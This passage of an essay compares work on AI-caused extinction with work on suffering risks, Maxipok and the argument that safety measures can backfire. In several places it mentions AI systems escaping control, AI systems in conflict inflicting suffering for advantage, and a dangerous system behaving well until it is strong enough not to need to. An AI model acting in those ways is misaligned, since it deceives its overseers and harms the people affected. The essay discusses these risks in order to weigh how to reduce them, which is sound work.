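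DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes three kinds of s-risk. Incidental ones are side effects, as when a civilisation runs detailed simulations for research and the simulated creatures suffer. Agential ones are deliberate: a sadistic dictator might cause them, or AI systems in conflict might inflict suffering to gain an advantage even though none of them values it. Natural ones involve no agent, as when animals on other planets suffer from hunger and disease. Suffering on a large scale therefore doesn't require cruelty. Hardly anyone wants farm animals to suffer, but factory farming causes them great suffering, and by 2020 people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat.

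### The same argument with a different outcome

Daniel sets out the following argument in order to reject it:

1. The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. So the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

Replacing "s-risks" with "extinction" gives the short form of the focus argument. Daniel, whose organisation works on s-risks, rejects the first premise because scope and severity alone don't show where work does the most good. That also depends on how probable a risk is, how tractable it is and how many people already work on it. Working on s-risks would make no sense if their probability were zero or if nothing could reduce it. The meteorite example exposed the same flaw in the focus argument.

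DiGiovanni's fuller case has three premises. First, we should focus on the long-term future, because it may contain most of the beings we can affect. Second, reducing intense suffering should be among our top priorities for that future. Third, the most effective way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes, because replacing one of these with a typical future would prevent far more suffering than replacing a typical future with one that has no suffering.

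The short form does not mention probability, so defenders of the focus argument can't accept it for extinction and reject it for s-risks just because s-risks seem improbable. They have to compare the two risks the same way they compare extinction with biased software.

### Probability and tractability

The usual reply is that extinction is much more likely. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, guesses in its guide *‘S-risks’* that outcomes worse than extinction are far less probable than extinction. This is partly why it concentrates on extinction. DiGiovanni agrees that the worst s-risks seem much less likely. Very few people want to increase suffering, and most intelligent agents would have other uses for their resources.

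Daniel thinks that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI, since both could result from superintelligent systems that nobody controls. The disagreement is partly about how to define s-risks. A future with trillions of mostly happy people could easily contain more suffering than Earth's whole history, but only a much smaller class of futures would be worse than extinction.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that vast numbers of future lives could be worse than death, because people who preferred to die could end their lives. The commenter makes an exception for suffering inflicted as a threat. The argument assumes that victims are able to end their lives, which was not true of Greta and is not true of farm animals.

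S-risks may be easier to prevent than extinction. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Tobias Baumann argues that avoiding specific terrible outcomes is a less ambitious goal than alignment with human values. Baumann adds that the main difficulty might be reliably guaranteeing anything about how advanced AI will behave, in which case s-risk work would have little advantage. Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that do what their users want, but no similar reason to take precautions against s-risks.

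80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work in the field, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) was hoping to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. There may therefore be good opportunities that nobody has taken, but there is also little experience to show which measures work.

Some work on AI safety would reduce the risks of both extinction and suffering, but some would mainly reduce one. Daniel imagines a guarantee that any superintelligent AI will shut down after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction, but would end any suffering the AI was causing. Disaster shelters help humanity survive without making its future better.

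Preventing extinction can even conflict with reducing s-risks. An AI system that is indifferent to people has no reason to make them suffer as an end in itself. A system that is almost aligned has goals that involve suffering, so an error might make it pursue suffering instead of avoiding it. DiGiovanni cites a harmless case at OpenAI, where researchers trained a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug made it maximise them. For this and other reasons, DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. If it increases them, we should subtract that harm from the benefit of work to prevent extinction.

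### Suffering and lost happiness

Baumann calls the choice between alignment and s-risk work "mainly a normative question", and a calculation shows why. Suppose a flourishing future has a value of 100 and extinction a value of 0, and a terrible future contains as much suffering as the flourishing one contains happiness. If suffering and happiness count equally, the terrible future has a value of −100. That is 200 less than the flourishing future, while extinction is 100 less. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the terrible future has a value of −1,000, which is 1,100 less than the flourishing one.

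| Weight on suffering | Loss from extinction | Loss from the terrible future | How likely the terrible future must be, relative to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,100 | 1/11 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,100 | 1/101 |

The last column shows the point at which work on either risk would do equally well if the two were equally tractable. People who think the terrible future is 50 times less likely than extinction should work on preventing extinction if they give suffering a weight of 10, and on preventing the terrible future if they give it a weight of 100. On some views, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Evidence about AI can change the probabilities in this comparison but not the weight given to suffering.

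People who are unsure of the weight can look for work that is good on many moral views. DiGiovanni argues that this favours reducing s-risks, because nearly everyone agrees that severe suffering is bad, while people disagree about what is good. Others reply that humanity should first make sure it survives, so that people have time to work out what matters. That would help only if survivors remained free to act on what they learned. They would not be free if AI systems or a dictator had taken control, as in many s-risk scenarios.

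### Two readings of "worst possible"

If we take "worst possible" literally, premise (3) is false on any view that considers some future of suffering worse than extinction. The focus argument then supports focusing on that future instead of extinction, however improbable that future is.

Taken literally, "the worst possible outcome" might not refer to a single outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes an "infernotopia" in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. An infernotopia ten times larger would be worse, so only the supply of resources seems to limit how bad an outcome can be. The worst outcome that physics allows might be one in which someone uses all of the roughly 10²² accessible star systems to cause suffering. Even people who work on s-risks do not plan around that outcome. DiGiovanni recommends avoiding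 the worst *plausible* outcomes, and calling an outcome plausible already involves a rough judgement of its probability.

Defenders of the focus argument can do the same and say that extinction is the worst outcome that is reasonably probable. But premise (3) then implies that extinction is likely enough to count and that everything worse is not.

The argument also needs a probability cut-off below which outcomes are ignored, and the choice of cut-off can determine which outcome counts as the worst. Suppose extinction has a probability of 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure from 2022, and a future worse than extinction has a probability of 0.05%. A cut-off of 1% excludes both, so the worst remaining outcome is some lesser disaster. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the worst outcome is extinction, and with a cut-off of 0.01%, it is the future worse than extinction. The argument gives no reason to prefer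 any of these cut-offs.

The best repair is to drop premise (3), since the other premises, read strictly, imply the conclusion without it. Work on extinction can prevent the most expected loss even if extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. But extinction work must then prevent more expected loss than the alternatives, including s-risk work.

### Whether future people count

How bad extinction is depends on how we value people who do not exist yet. The total view adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so it implies that extinction would be an enormous loss. Greaves points out that this may not follow on other views. On person-affecting views, roughly, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and never existing is not bad for anybody. According to a principle called the Asymmetry, creating a miserable person is bad, but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

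In an invented example, the eight billion people now alive each have half a good life left, worth four billion good lives in total. If humanity survives, 900 billion future people will have good lives, worth 1 each, and ten billion will have miserable ones, worth −10 each. The table compares survival with immediate, painless extinction.

| View | Value of survival, in billions of good lives |
|---|---|
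| Total view | 4 + 900 − 100 = 804 |
| Only people now alive count | 4 |
| Asymmetry, with happy future lives neutral | 4 − 100 = −96 |
| Suffering counts 20 times as much as happiness | 4 + 900 − 2,000 = −1,096 |

People who count only those now alive still think extinction is terrible, but about 200 times less bad than on the total view. Even they should reject a literal reading of premise (3), because a regime that tortured everyone now alive for decades would be worse than a painless end. In the last two rows, survival is worse than extinction. This would not justify killing anyone, since people who hold such views can also believe that murder violates the victims' rights. They can instead work to make the miserable lives less likely.

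Some people think extinction would be good for other reasons. Greaves mentions the view that humans harm other species so much that the world would be better without us. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns about utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it. Someone who values such a future highly enough could accept human extinction for its sake, so people can disagree about premise (3) even if they all add up welfare impartially.

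### Catastrophe as lost expected value

One response is to replace extinction with a wider category of outcomes that are about as bad. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future. Leaving permanence aside, an event C meets this definition if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X]).

Here V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value as things stand, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The number α is a large fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.9. The left-hand side is the expected value that C would destroy, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy.

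Suppose that E[V] is 100, extinction has a value of 0 and α is 0.9. A future of suffering with a value of −300 would be a loss of 400, four times the loss from extinction. Now suppose a worldwide dictatorship has a value of 0 if it lasts, but has a 1% chance of being overthrown and replaced by a future worth 100. Its expected value is 1, a loss of 99, so it is an existential catastrophe even though humanity might recover. Bostrom and Ord instead define existential catastrophe by the destruction of humanity's potential. If "potential" means the best future still possible, this dictatorship destroys none of it, which is why Greaves prefers expected value.

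In the phrase "if C", Greaves is asking how things would go as a result of C, without treating C as evidence of what had already happened. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and people later find out. Their expectations for the future collapse when they learn of it, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, so the discovery should not count as the catastrophe.

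The word "permanent" excludes some outcomes that would be as bad as extinction. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, after which the world returns to normal. This temporary catastrophe could lose as much value as extinction. Greaves suggests excluding such cases because they are unrealistic, so the definition covers the catastrophes people worry about rather than every outcome as bad as extinction.

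The definition also uses extinction as its benchmark, which works only if extinction is very bad. In the third row of the table above, survival is worth −96 and extinction 0, so with α at 0.5 the right-hand side of the inequality is −48. An event that improved the future by 40 would have a "loss" of −40, which is greater than −48, so it would satisfy the inequality. Greaves acknowledges that people who don't think extinction is very bad need a different benchmark.

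### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom's Maxipok rule uses the wider category of existential catastrophe. Under this rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Maxipok avoids the objection that extinction is not the only terrible outcome, but it treats all OK outcomes alike, even if some are much better than others.

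MacAskill and Assadi measure what this leaves out. They compare an action x with a baseline action b, which is to waste the time or money. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if we do x and avoid catastrophe. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, x improves expected value by

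P_xK_x − P_bK_b = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The term (P_x − P_b)K_b is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term P_x(K_x − K_b) is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if we survive. Maxipok is based only on existential impact.

In their main example, terrorists will soon have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable.

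| | Probability of survival (P) | Value if we survive (K) | Expected value (P × K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Forming the government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so expected value falls by 0.04. Following Maxipok would still mean forming it. The government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%. The figures are invented, but they show that preventing extinction can be a mistake even for people who care above all about the long-term future.

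Because the formula gives every catastrophe a value of zero, it counts extinction and a future of torment as equally bad. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system escapes control and creates a future with a value of −2. A fail-safe measure, which Baumann describes as one that makes failures more benign, would change that outcome to painless extinction. This would raise expected value by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, but P and K would stay the same, so the measure's impact under the formula would be zero. To include s-risks, we need another term for how bad catastrophes are when they happen.

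### The Dichotomy assumption

Maxipok would be a good rule if the futures in which humanity survives hardly differed in value. The assumption that could justify it, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, is that nearly all possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with some very high value, and that nothing we do can move the future outside them. If Dichotomy were true, no government could make the future 5% worse, unless 5% was too small a difference to matter. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

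Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator who rules the world. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even people who spend their wealth on their ideals could be mistaken about what is valuable, and build endless temples to a favoured god.

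Another argument is that value has an upper limit, and that any decent future would come close to it. A hundred billion happy, free people living in peace might already be nearly as good as a future can get. But there does not seem to be a similar limit on how bad a future can be. If the best future is worth no more than one good solar system, then filling 10²² star systems with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gives such an outcome more than about one chance in 10²² must then conclude that humanity's survival has negative expected value, contrary to the assumption behind Maxipok.

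The last argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, in which case only futures devoted to it would have much value. There is some support for this in a survey where more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But there is also some evidence against it, because sensations such as brightness grow much more slowly than the stimulus that causes them. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best use is so much better than the rest.

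They add that different groups may divide the resources of space. If half went to people who used them in the best way, the future would have about half its possible value, so it would fall in neither cluster. Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose we are 70% confident that the value of the future will be within 10 points of either 0 or 100, and otherwise think that every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Then there is a 24% chance that it will be between 10 and 90. One could still defend Dichotomy if the stakes were much higher in the cases where it is true, but giving those cases extra weight leads to the problems of fanaticism.

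### Lasting effects and practical rules

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still defend a focus on survival by arguing that the effects of everything else fade. MacAskill and Assadi answer that values and institutions could become permanent this century, and they consider this at least as likely as extinction. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. Groups that settle distant star systems might be able to defend them forever.

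Even if everything except the end of civilisation did fade, this would not support work on extinction from AI. An AI system that killed everyone could carry on the civilisation humans started. If only that civilisation's survival matters, aligning AI is not a priority, although many people who worry about extinction consider it the most urgent task.

Some readers thought *Against Maxipok* attacked too strong a version of the rule. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb, and one commenter argued that we should judge it by how often it is good advice compared with other rules. The commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most things that could permanently take us away from the best futures would leave us with less than a tenth of those futures' value. Those would count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. On this view,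 the world government is a rare exception. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of how rare such exceptions are.

Another commenter thought Maxipok would be easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on which values should shape it permanently. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant suggested that this difference makes extinction work more tractable and work on values more neglected, and MacAskill accepted that framing. He noted that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 340 million Americans die is worth $3.4 trillion to the United States alone.

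A rule that many governments will follow may do more good than a better one that they reject. But people could agree that extinction is the worst outcome they face and still disagree about how to reduce the risk. A reader of Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, objected that nobody knows whether slowing AI development would reduce existential risk more than continuing in the hope of solving alignment first.

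## Whether effort should go to the largest expected loss

Defenders of the focus argument often move from "extinction is the worst outcome" to "extinction accounts for most of the expected loss", and then to "work on extinction prevents the most loss". Neither conclusion follows from the claim before it. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster that kills ten million people, which is an expected loss of two million lives. If extinction has a probability of 1%, its expected loss is 83 million lives, about 98% of the total. If its probability is 0.01%, its expected loss is 830,000 lives, only about 29% of the total, though it is still the worse outcome. Even when extinction accounts for 98% of the expected loss, other work may save more lives if extinction is very hard to prevent.

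### How much of the loss the worst cases hold

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann asks whether people who want to reduce future suffering should concentrate on the worst futures. Baumann's "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" is that these futures account for most expected suffering. We can ask the same question about deaths or any other loss.

To test the hypothesis, we rank the possible futures from worst to best and work out how much of the expected suffering comes from the worst 1%, 5% or 10% by probability. Baumann suggests that the worst futures might count as dominant if the worst 1% account for more than half of the total, or if the worst 5% account for more than 80%, while admitting that any cut-off is arbitrary.

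Another test uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If S(α) is the expected suffering from the worst fraction α of futures, and S(1) is the total, the coefficient is

G = (2/S(1)) × ∫₀¹ S(α) dα − 1.

If all futures were equally bad, the worst tenth would contain a tenth of the suffering, the worst half would contain half, and so on. The integral would be S(1)/2, so G would be 0. If nearly all the suffering were in a tiny fraction of futures, S(α) would be close to S(1) for almost every α, and G would be close to 1. Baumann suggests that a G of at least 0.75 could count as dominance. For comparison, the coefficient for global income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

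The result depends on how widely the outcomes are spread. Baumann thinks a log-normal distribution is a plausible model, because such distributions arise when many independent factors multiply. The factors here might include how far powerful groups cooperate and what they value. The spread of a log-normal distribution depends on sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the logarithm of the outcome.

| σ | How bad the mildest of the worst 1% is, compared with the median | Share held by the worst 1% | Share held by the worst 5% | Gini coefficient |
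|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 9% | 26% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 105 times | 37% | 64% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1,070 times | 75% | 91% | 0.97 |

The worst futures fail every test when σ is 1, pass only the Gini test when σ is 2, and pass all three when σ is 3. So if σ is 2, people could agree on the whole distribution and still disagree about whether the worst futures dominate. Nobody knows what σ is for the future, and Baumann leaves this question open.

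Other distributions give equally mixed results. Extreme cases don't dominate under a normal distribution, which arises when many factors add up. An exponential distribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. A Pareto distribution with index a has a coefficient of 1/(2a − 1), which is 0.5 when a is 1.5 and 0.83 when a is 1.1.

Baumann also considers how people deal with other dangers. Deaths in wars seem to follow a Pareto distribution, so it may make sense to concentrate on preventing the worst wars. People prepare for severe natural disasters, but they don't plan around an earthquake that kills half the population. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their money on the worst crimes.

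The worst futures could be many orders of magnitude worse than the rest, because most futures contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum. Baumann is not convinced that this makes the future a special case, since the number of deaths in a war can also vary by many orders of magnitude. The conclusion is that a significant share of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

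The answer also depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the universe contains a million times more life than we thought. Nearly all expected suffering would then lie in that scenario, but knowing this doesn't help anyone choose a project. Baumann therefore prefers to compare how much suffering we would expect, given what we know now, from different states that civilisation might reach, such as one in which hostile groups share power.

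The worst 1% of futures may include many different disasters, so even if they account for most of the expected loss, that would not show that extinction does, let alone extinction by one particular route. Baumann points out that people can accept that the worst futures dominate and still prefer measures that help in many scenarios, because some of the ways things could go badly are unknown.

### What one more team would prevent

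Baumann also warns that it may be impossible to do much about the worst cases, perhaps because the difficulty of preventing suffering is what makes them so bad. Premise (2) is about how much expected loss one more unit of effort would prevent, which can be small even where the total expected loss is large.

Suppose that AI has a just under 5% chance of causing extinction, an expected loss of 400 million lives, and that other AI disasters have an expected loss of 10 million. One more research team could work on either.

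| | Expected loss | Share one team removes | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 400 million | 0.001% | 4,000 |
| Other disasters | 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 |

Extinction accounts for 98% of the expected loss, but the team would save two and a half times as many lives by working on the other disasters. To save as many by working on extinction, it would have to remove 0.0025% of that risk. The threshold formula is the same comparison, starting from the probability.

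The marginal effect also changes as more people join a field, because the first teams can take the most promising projects and later teams must choose from what is left. Suppose, in a different example, that the first team to work on extinction saves 12,000 lives in expectation and the first to work on other disasters saves 4,000. In both fields, the k-th team saves 1/k as many lives as the first, so the second saves half as many and the third saves a third as many. The table shows what four teams can achieve.

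| Teams on extinction | Teams on other disasters | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 26,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 24,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 19,333 |
| 0 | 4 | 8,333 |

The best division of four teams is three on extinction and one on other disasters, because a fourth team on extinction would save 3,000 people, whereas the first team on other disasters would save 4,000. With eight teams, the best division is six on extinction and two on other disasters. These figures therefore support focusing on extinction if "focus" means giving it most of the effort, but not if it means working on extinction alone.

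One team usually can't split its effort between extinction and other disasters, so its best choice depends on what other teams are doing. If three teams already work on extinction risk and none on other disasters, the next team should work on other disasters, even if its members accept every premise of the focus argument. If other disasters later attract more people, the same reasoning could lead a new team to work on extinction risk.

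Estimates of how quickly returns diminish in AI safety are mostly guesswork. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model of AI development which assumes that half of the usual progress in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, while the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that developers give to safety. Quadrupling that share doubles the second half, so safety knowledge grows only 1.5 times as fast. The square root is an assumption, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) states that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

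Returns can also increase at first. A new field may achieve little until it has enough people to check one another's work. If so, four teams in one field might do better than two in each of two fields. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that safety knowledge gained now will keep making later, stronger models safer, which favours starting early even if the first results seem modest.

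### Planning for the cases where work can help

Some people who work on AI risk recommend focusing on scenarios where their efforts could change the result. *Different Senses of Alignment by Default*, a blog post, describes five views about alignment, ranging from the view that it is guaranteed to the view that it is nearly impossible. Special effort is wasted if alignment is guaranteed. If it is nearly impossible, research achieves very little, and restricting AI development might work but is extremely hard to coordinate. The post therefore recommends planning mainly for the worlds in between, where alignment needs special effort that is likely to succeed. The author thinks there is a slightly less than 50% chance that we live in such a world.

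*Continue working on hard alignment* makes a similar comparison. It multiplies the probability that alignment is hard by the value we could secure if it is, and compares the result with the same product for easy alignment. *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* applies this kind of reasoning to when artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) will arrive. It recommends putting extra effort into plans that would work if it arrives soon, because people will have more time to prepare, and probably more colleagues, if it arrives later.

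Card players call this playing to your outs. An out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one, and players who are behind may do best to play as if it will come. The idea of dying with dignity comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity is very likely doomed. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish finds that idea demotivating and prefers the card player's attitude.

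Expected value supports the advice, as an invented example shows. A research programme would help only if alignment is solvable with effort.

| | Probability | Risk of extinction without the research | Risk of extinction with the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment happens anyway | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Alignment is solvable with effort | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| Alignment is too hard | 10% | 90% | 90% |

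The overall risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 15%. Nine of those fifteen percentage points come from the case where alignment is too hard, but the research helps only in the case where alignment is solvable, so researchers should design the programme for that case.

They risk treating a convenient assumption as a fact. The research lowers the overall risk by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 percentage points. Suppose a campaign for a treaty has an 8% chance of preventing extinction, however difficult alignment is. It lowers the risk by 8% of 15%, or 1.2 points, twice as much as the research. But people who assume that alignment is solvable would think the research lowers the risk by 2 points and the treaty by only 8% of 20%, or 1.6 points. They would mistakenly choose the research.

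The mistake gets worse with each added assumption. A plan might depend on alignment being solvable, the first dangerous systems being easy to inspect, companies cooperating, and governments acting in time. If each has a 50% probability given the ones before it, the plan has about a 6% chance of being relevant. It may still be the best plan available, but its supporters have to multiply its benefits by 0.06 before comparing it with anything else.

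### When safety work makes failure worse

These examples assume that safety work does no harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that some of it may. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but here it will only let her climb higher before she falls. She may then die instead of breaking a few bones, so we shouldn't give it to her.

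The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make the world worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to safety measures in general, since some, such as locking your front door, don't help anyone create a more dangerous threat.

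Suppose that failure is certain without a safety measure, and that with the measure, any failure that still happened would be m times as deadly. The measure reduces expected deaths only if its probability of preventing failure altogether is above 1 − 1/m. This threshold is 50% if the failure would be twice as deadly, and 99% if it would be a hundred times as deadly. So the argument can hold even if failure may not be inevitable, provided that safety measures greatly increase how powerful AI becomes before it fails.

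Optimists reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. A risk in every year does not make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 1% this year and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is less than 2%. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can improve like this, for three reasons:

- Bottlenecking: every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can be.
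- The perfection barrier: near-perfect safety requires precision, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random.
- Equilibrium fluctuation: if AI also strengthens our defences, defence and danger may be evenly matched on average, but the danger will sometimes get ahead. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, so that the later Luthor first gains the upper hand, the worse the disaster.

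These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect. But they don't show how much a particular measure increases the power of AI, and the argument works only if the increase is large. If companies would build more powerful systems with or without the measure, m is close to 1, and even a small chance of preventing failure justifies the measure.

Another reply is that we could make failures less harmful, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that such measures can also change when failures happen. Suppose damage grows with the square of time. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. One that is equally likely in year 5 or year 15 does (25 + 225)/2 = 125 on average, although the average date is the same. They accept that some measures both prevent failures and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and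 let her slow herself if she did. They could be a good idea even if she climbed higher.

A third group of critics think we should consider the whole future, not only the first failure. A larger early failure might teach people more, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times worse, since the attack will now hit the town, but we should obviously still save it. They agree, but reply that AI is less predictable. If losing the village might lead to better protection for the town, the choice becomes much harder.

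Commenters on a forum post of Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's abstract raised briefer objections. One thought the argument assumed its conclusion. Another pointed out that many people who fear extinction mainly want to pause or halt AI development, which would stop AI from becoming more powerful. Premise 3 does not hold for a pause, and the paper suggests that its argument might support a ban on some AI research. So even if the argument is sound, it could be a reason to move effort from technical safety to restraining AI development, while still focusing on extinction. It could also count against some work on present harms, because making today's systems more reliable may encourage companies to build stronger ones.

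Safety measures have partly backfired in other fields. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that people drove more aggressively after seat belts became compulsory, which offset some of the protection. If the offset is only partial, the measure still helps, so this precedent is a reason to lower our estimates of what safety work achieves, but not to abandon it. The effect of a measure can also depend on whom it covers. In a theoretical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), weak rules can backfire if they apply only to the specialists who adapt an AI system for particular uses, while suitable rules for both the specialists and the system's creators improve safety.

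In a related argument, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that preventing accidents could increase existential risk, because the public may not support a ban on dangerous research until an accident has frightened them. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that we may let serious harm become more likely for such an uncertain benefit. The accident would also have to be large enough that companies couldn't dismiss it as a fixable glitch, but small enough that people could still respond. Such an accident might never happen, since a dangerous system could behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. Preventing minor accidents also teaches people how to prevent major ones.

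*Will there be warning shots?* is even more pessimistic and calls it a fantasy that a large enough shock would make the world respond sensibly. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne clarify that they want people to prepare to use any accident to push for a ban, and that they do not support causing accidents.

### Whether attention to extinction displaces present harms

Many critics, including the editors of *Nature* whom Price answers, object that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of this objection that makes four claims. They found no evidence for the claim about hype and investment. The other three are that such talk lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

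Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these claims either. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is always zero-sum, because concern about extinction may lead people to consider other risks too. But they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, time spent removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

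The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each participant to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in style.

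Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading no headlines. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of tests, and a low value means the result would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect.

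| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only result that fits the distraction objection is the 0.42-point drop in perceived impact in the second experiment. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as evidence that concern about one danger from AI usually adds to concern about others.

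The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation, but they didn't test whether years of such headlines would. They also measured the opinions of ordinary people, not the decisions of funders, newspaper editors or legislators. And participants rated each danger separately, so they could give every one a higher score, whereas a foundation with $10 million has to spend less on one danger to spend more on another, and a researcher who moves to alignment has to stop auditing software.

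Finding out whether extinction work takes money and staff from other work requires tracing where they would otherwise have gone, which surveys of public opinion can't do. Suppose a campaign about extinction raises $100 million, with $90 million from donors who would otherwise have given nothing to AI work and $10 million from donors who would have funded work on fairness. The campaign has then diverted $10 million from fairness work, much less than its total suggests. The objection that extinction work draws resources away from other work would be much stronger if most of the money had come from donors who would have funded fairness.

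Under the focus argument, effort should move from some problems to others, so displacement alone also isn't an objection for people who accept premise (2). Critics need to show that the displaced work would have prevented more expected loss, or that people have other reasons to continue it, such as promises or the claims of those it protects.

People who want action on extinction may have a reason to talk about other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If public pressure leads to rules that also make extinction less likely, campaigners could do more to prevent extinction by talking less about it and more about these other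 harms.

### Work that reduces both kinds of harm

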